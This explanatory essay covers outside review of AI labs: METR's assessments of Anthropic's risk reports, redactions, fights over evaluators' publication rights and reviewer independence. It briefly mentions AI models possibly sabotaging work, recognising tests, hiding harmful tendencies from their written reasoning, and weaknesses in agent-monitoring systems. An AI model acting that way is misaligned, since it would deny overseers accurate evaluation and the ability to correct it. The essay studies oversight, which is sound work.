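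A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cites the filter gap as one reason that a second rating, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, had worsened. The blogger also thought Anthropic had become less sure that the risk from automated R&D was "low", because its best tests of the relevant skills had become too easy. The post describes that rating as unchanged, although METR had summarised the February conclusion as "very low". If close readers of these reports can't agree on how many ratings changed, Anthropic should print a table of the old and new ones.

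In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz concluded that he had been wrong to doubt the reports would be useful. He was grateful that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed so much, some of it alarming, and thought slightly better of the company for it. He made this conditional on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

### Two reviews with very different access

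METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

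For the automated R&D section, Anthropic gave METR far more access. METR's staff saw data on how Anthropic trains its models, test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed Anthropic employees.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. Five days later, Anthropic said in its share filing that it had met its AI research threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

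METR published a broader study on the same day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Private evidence therefore seems to have changed the answer to whether AI progress has accelerated.

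But outsiders cannot see most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. A year earlier, the redactions had been small. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

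Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. There are both commercial and safety reasons to do this. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing methods for faster research would add to it. Both motives support the same redactions, so the redactions do not show which one mattered more.

METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. More critics would help in such a case. Outside economists and engineers might have found an interpretation that both teams missed, but they would have needed the figures. Mowshowitz preferred a redacted report to none, but he wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full version.

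### The dispute over publication rights

Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside an AI company. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit them, and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for the companies to meet.

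Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), however, reported that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators who worked inside one company might take its secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can be the same information a reviewer needs to judge the risk.

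*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, and that it kept a right to approve reports only from new firms still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

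Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms of the misalignment review that METR published a week later. Anthropic could veto that review, even though METR had worked with the company for over a year by then. Anthropic did not use its veto, so METR may in practice have decided what to publish. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

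On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. These terms come from a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

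Removing the veto was an improvement because Anthropic can no longer stop METR from telling the public that it disagrees. But METR published its heavily redacted study three weeks after the announcement, so the new terms allow a company to hide a great deal of evidence.

The companies had been reluctant before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let every participating company redact or anonymise any private information about itself, or withdraw partway through for any reason. METR showed them a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details that supported its claims were cut without a note.

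### Reviewers chosen by the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI.

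METR's record can support either side of this argument. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four of these reviews:

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main objection | What else persuaded METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 | Harmful tendencies might not show in written reasoning | Experience with earlier models, and Opus 4's limited abilities |
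| March 2026 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | The model might recognise tests | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated R&D | The evidence was inadequate | METR's own later tests, and no public reports of automation |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated R&D | The models might have crossed the warning threshold | Internal data, mostly redacted |

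A friendly reviewer would produce this pattern, but so would an honest one if the risk was low. METR's objections are better evidence of its independence than its verdicts are, because a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say publicly that the company had miscounted its own survey and that its evidence was inadequate.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic could not take back. Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident inspectors in the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. METR can object in public, and ending the arrangement would do some harm to Anthropic's reputation. That may be enough while the company wants to look open. METR's lack of authority would matter much more if it ever concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

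Money creates a separate problem. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator, and has acknowledged that evaluation should not work this way. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to manage without fees from the companies it reviews, but it still needs them to grant access. A regulator could assign reviewers to companies and pay the reviewers from a common fund. Companies would then no longer pay their own reviewers and would have much less say in choosing them, but the pool of people with the right skills would be just as small.

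Outside reviewers can also test a company's systems themselves. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two reviewers could run the same test separately, readers would have to take less on trust.

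### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, four days before the Reuters story, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

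The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have reasonable rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while trying to help a reviewer. To judge the accounts, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised, but the information in dispute is confidential.

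Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. METR learned of the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning because it asked follow-up questions and people at Anthropic looked into them. An employee who is unsure whether an answer could get them fired will probably pass the question to a lawyer. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. A written rule protecting employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith would reassure them more, and would be little burden to a company if it has nothing to hide from its reviewers.
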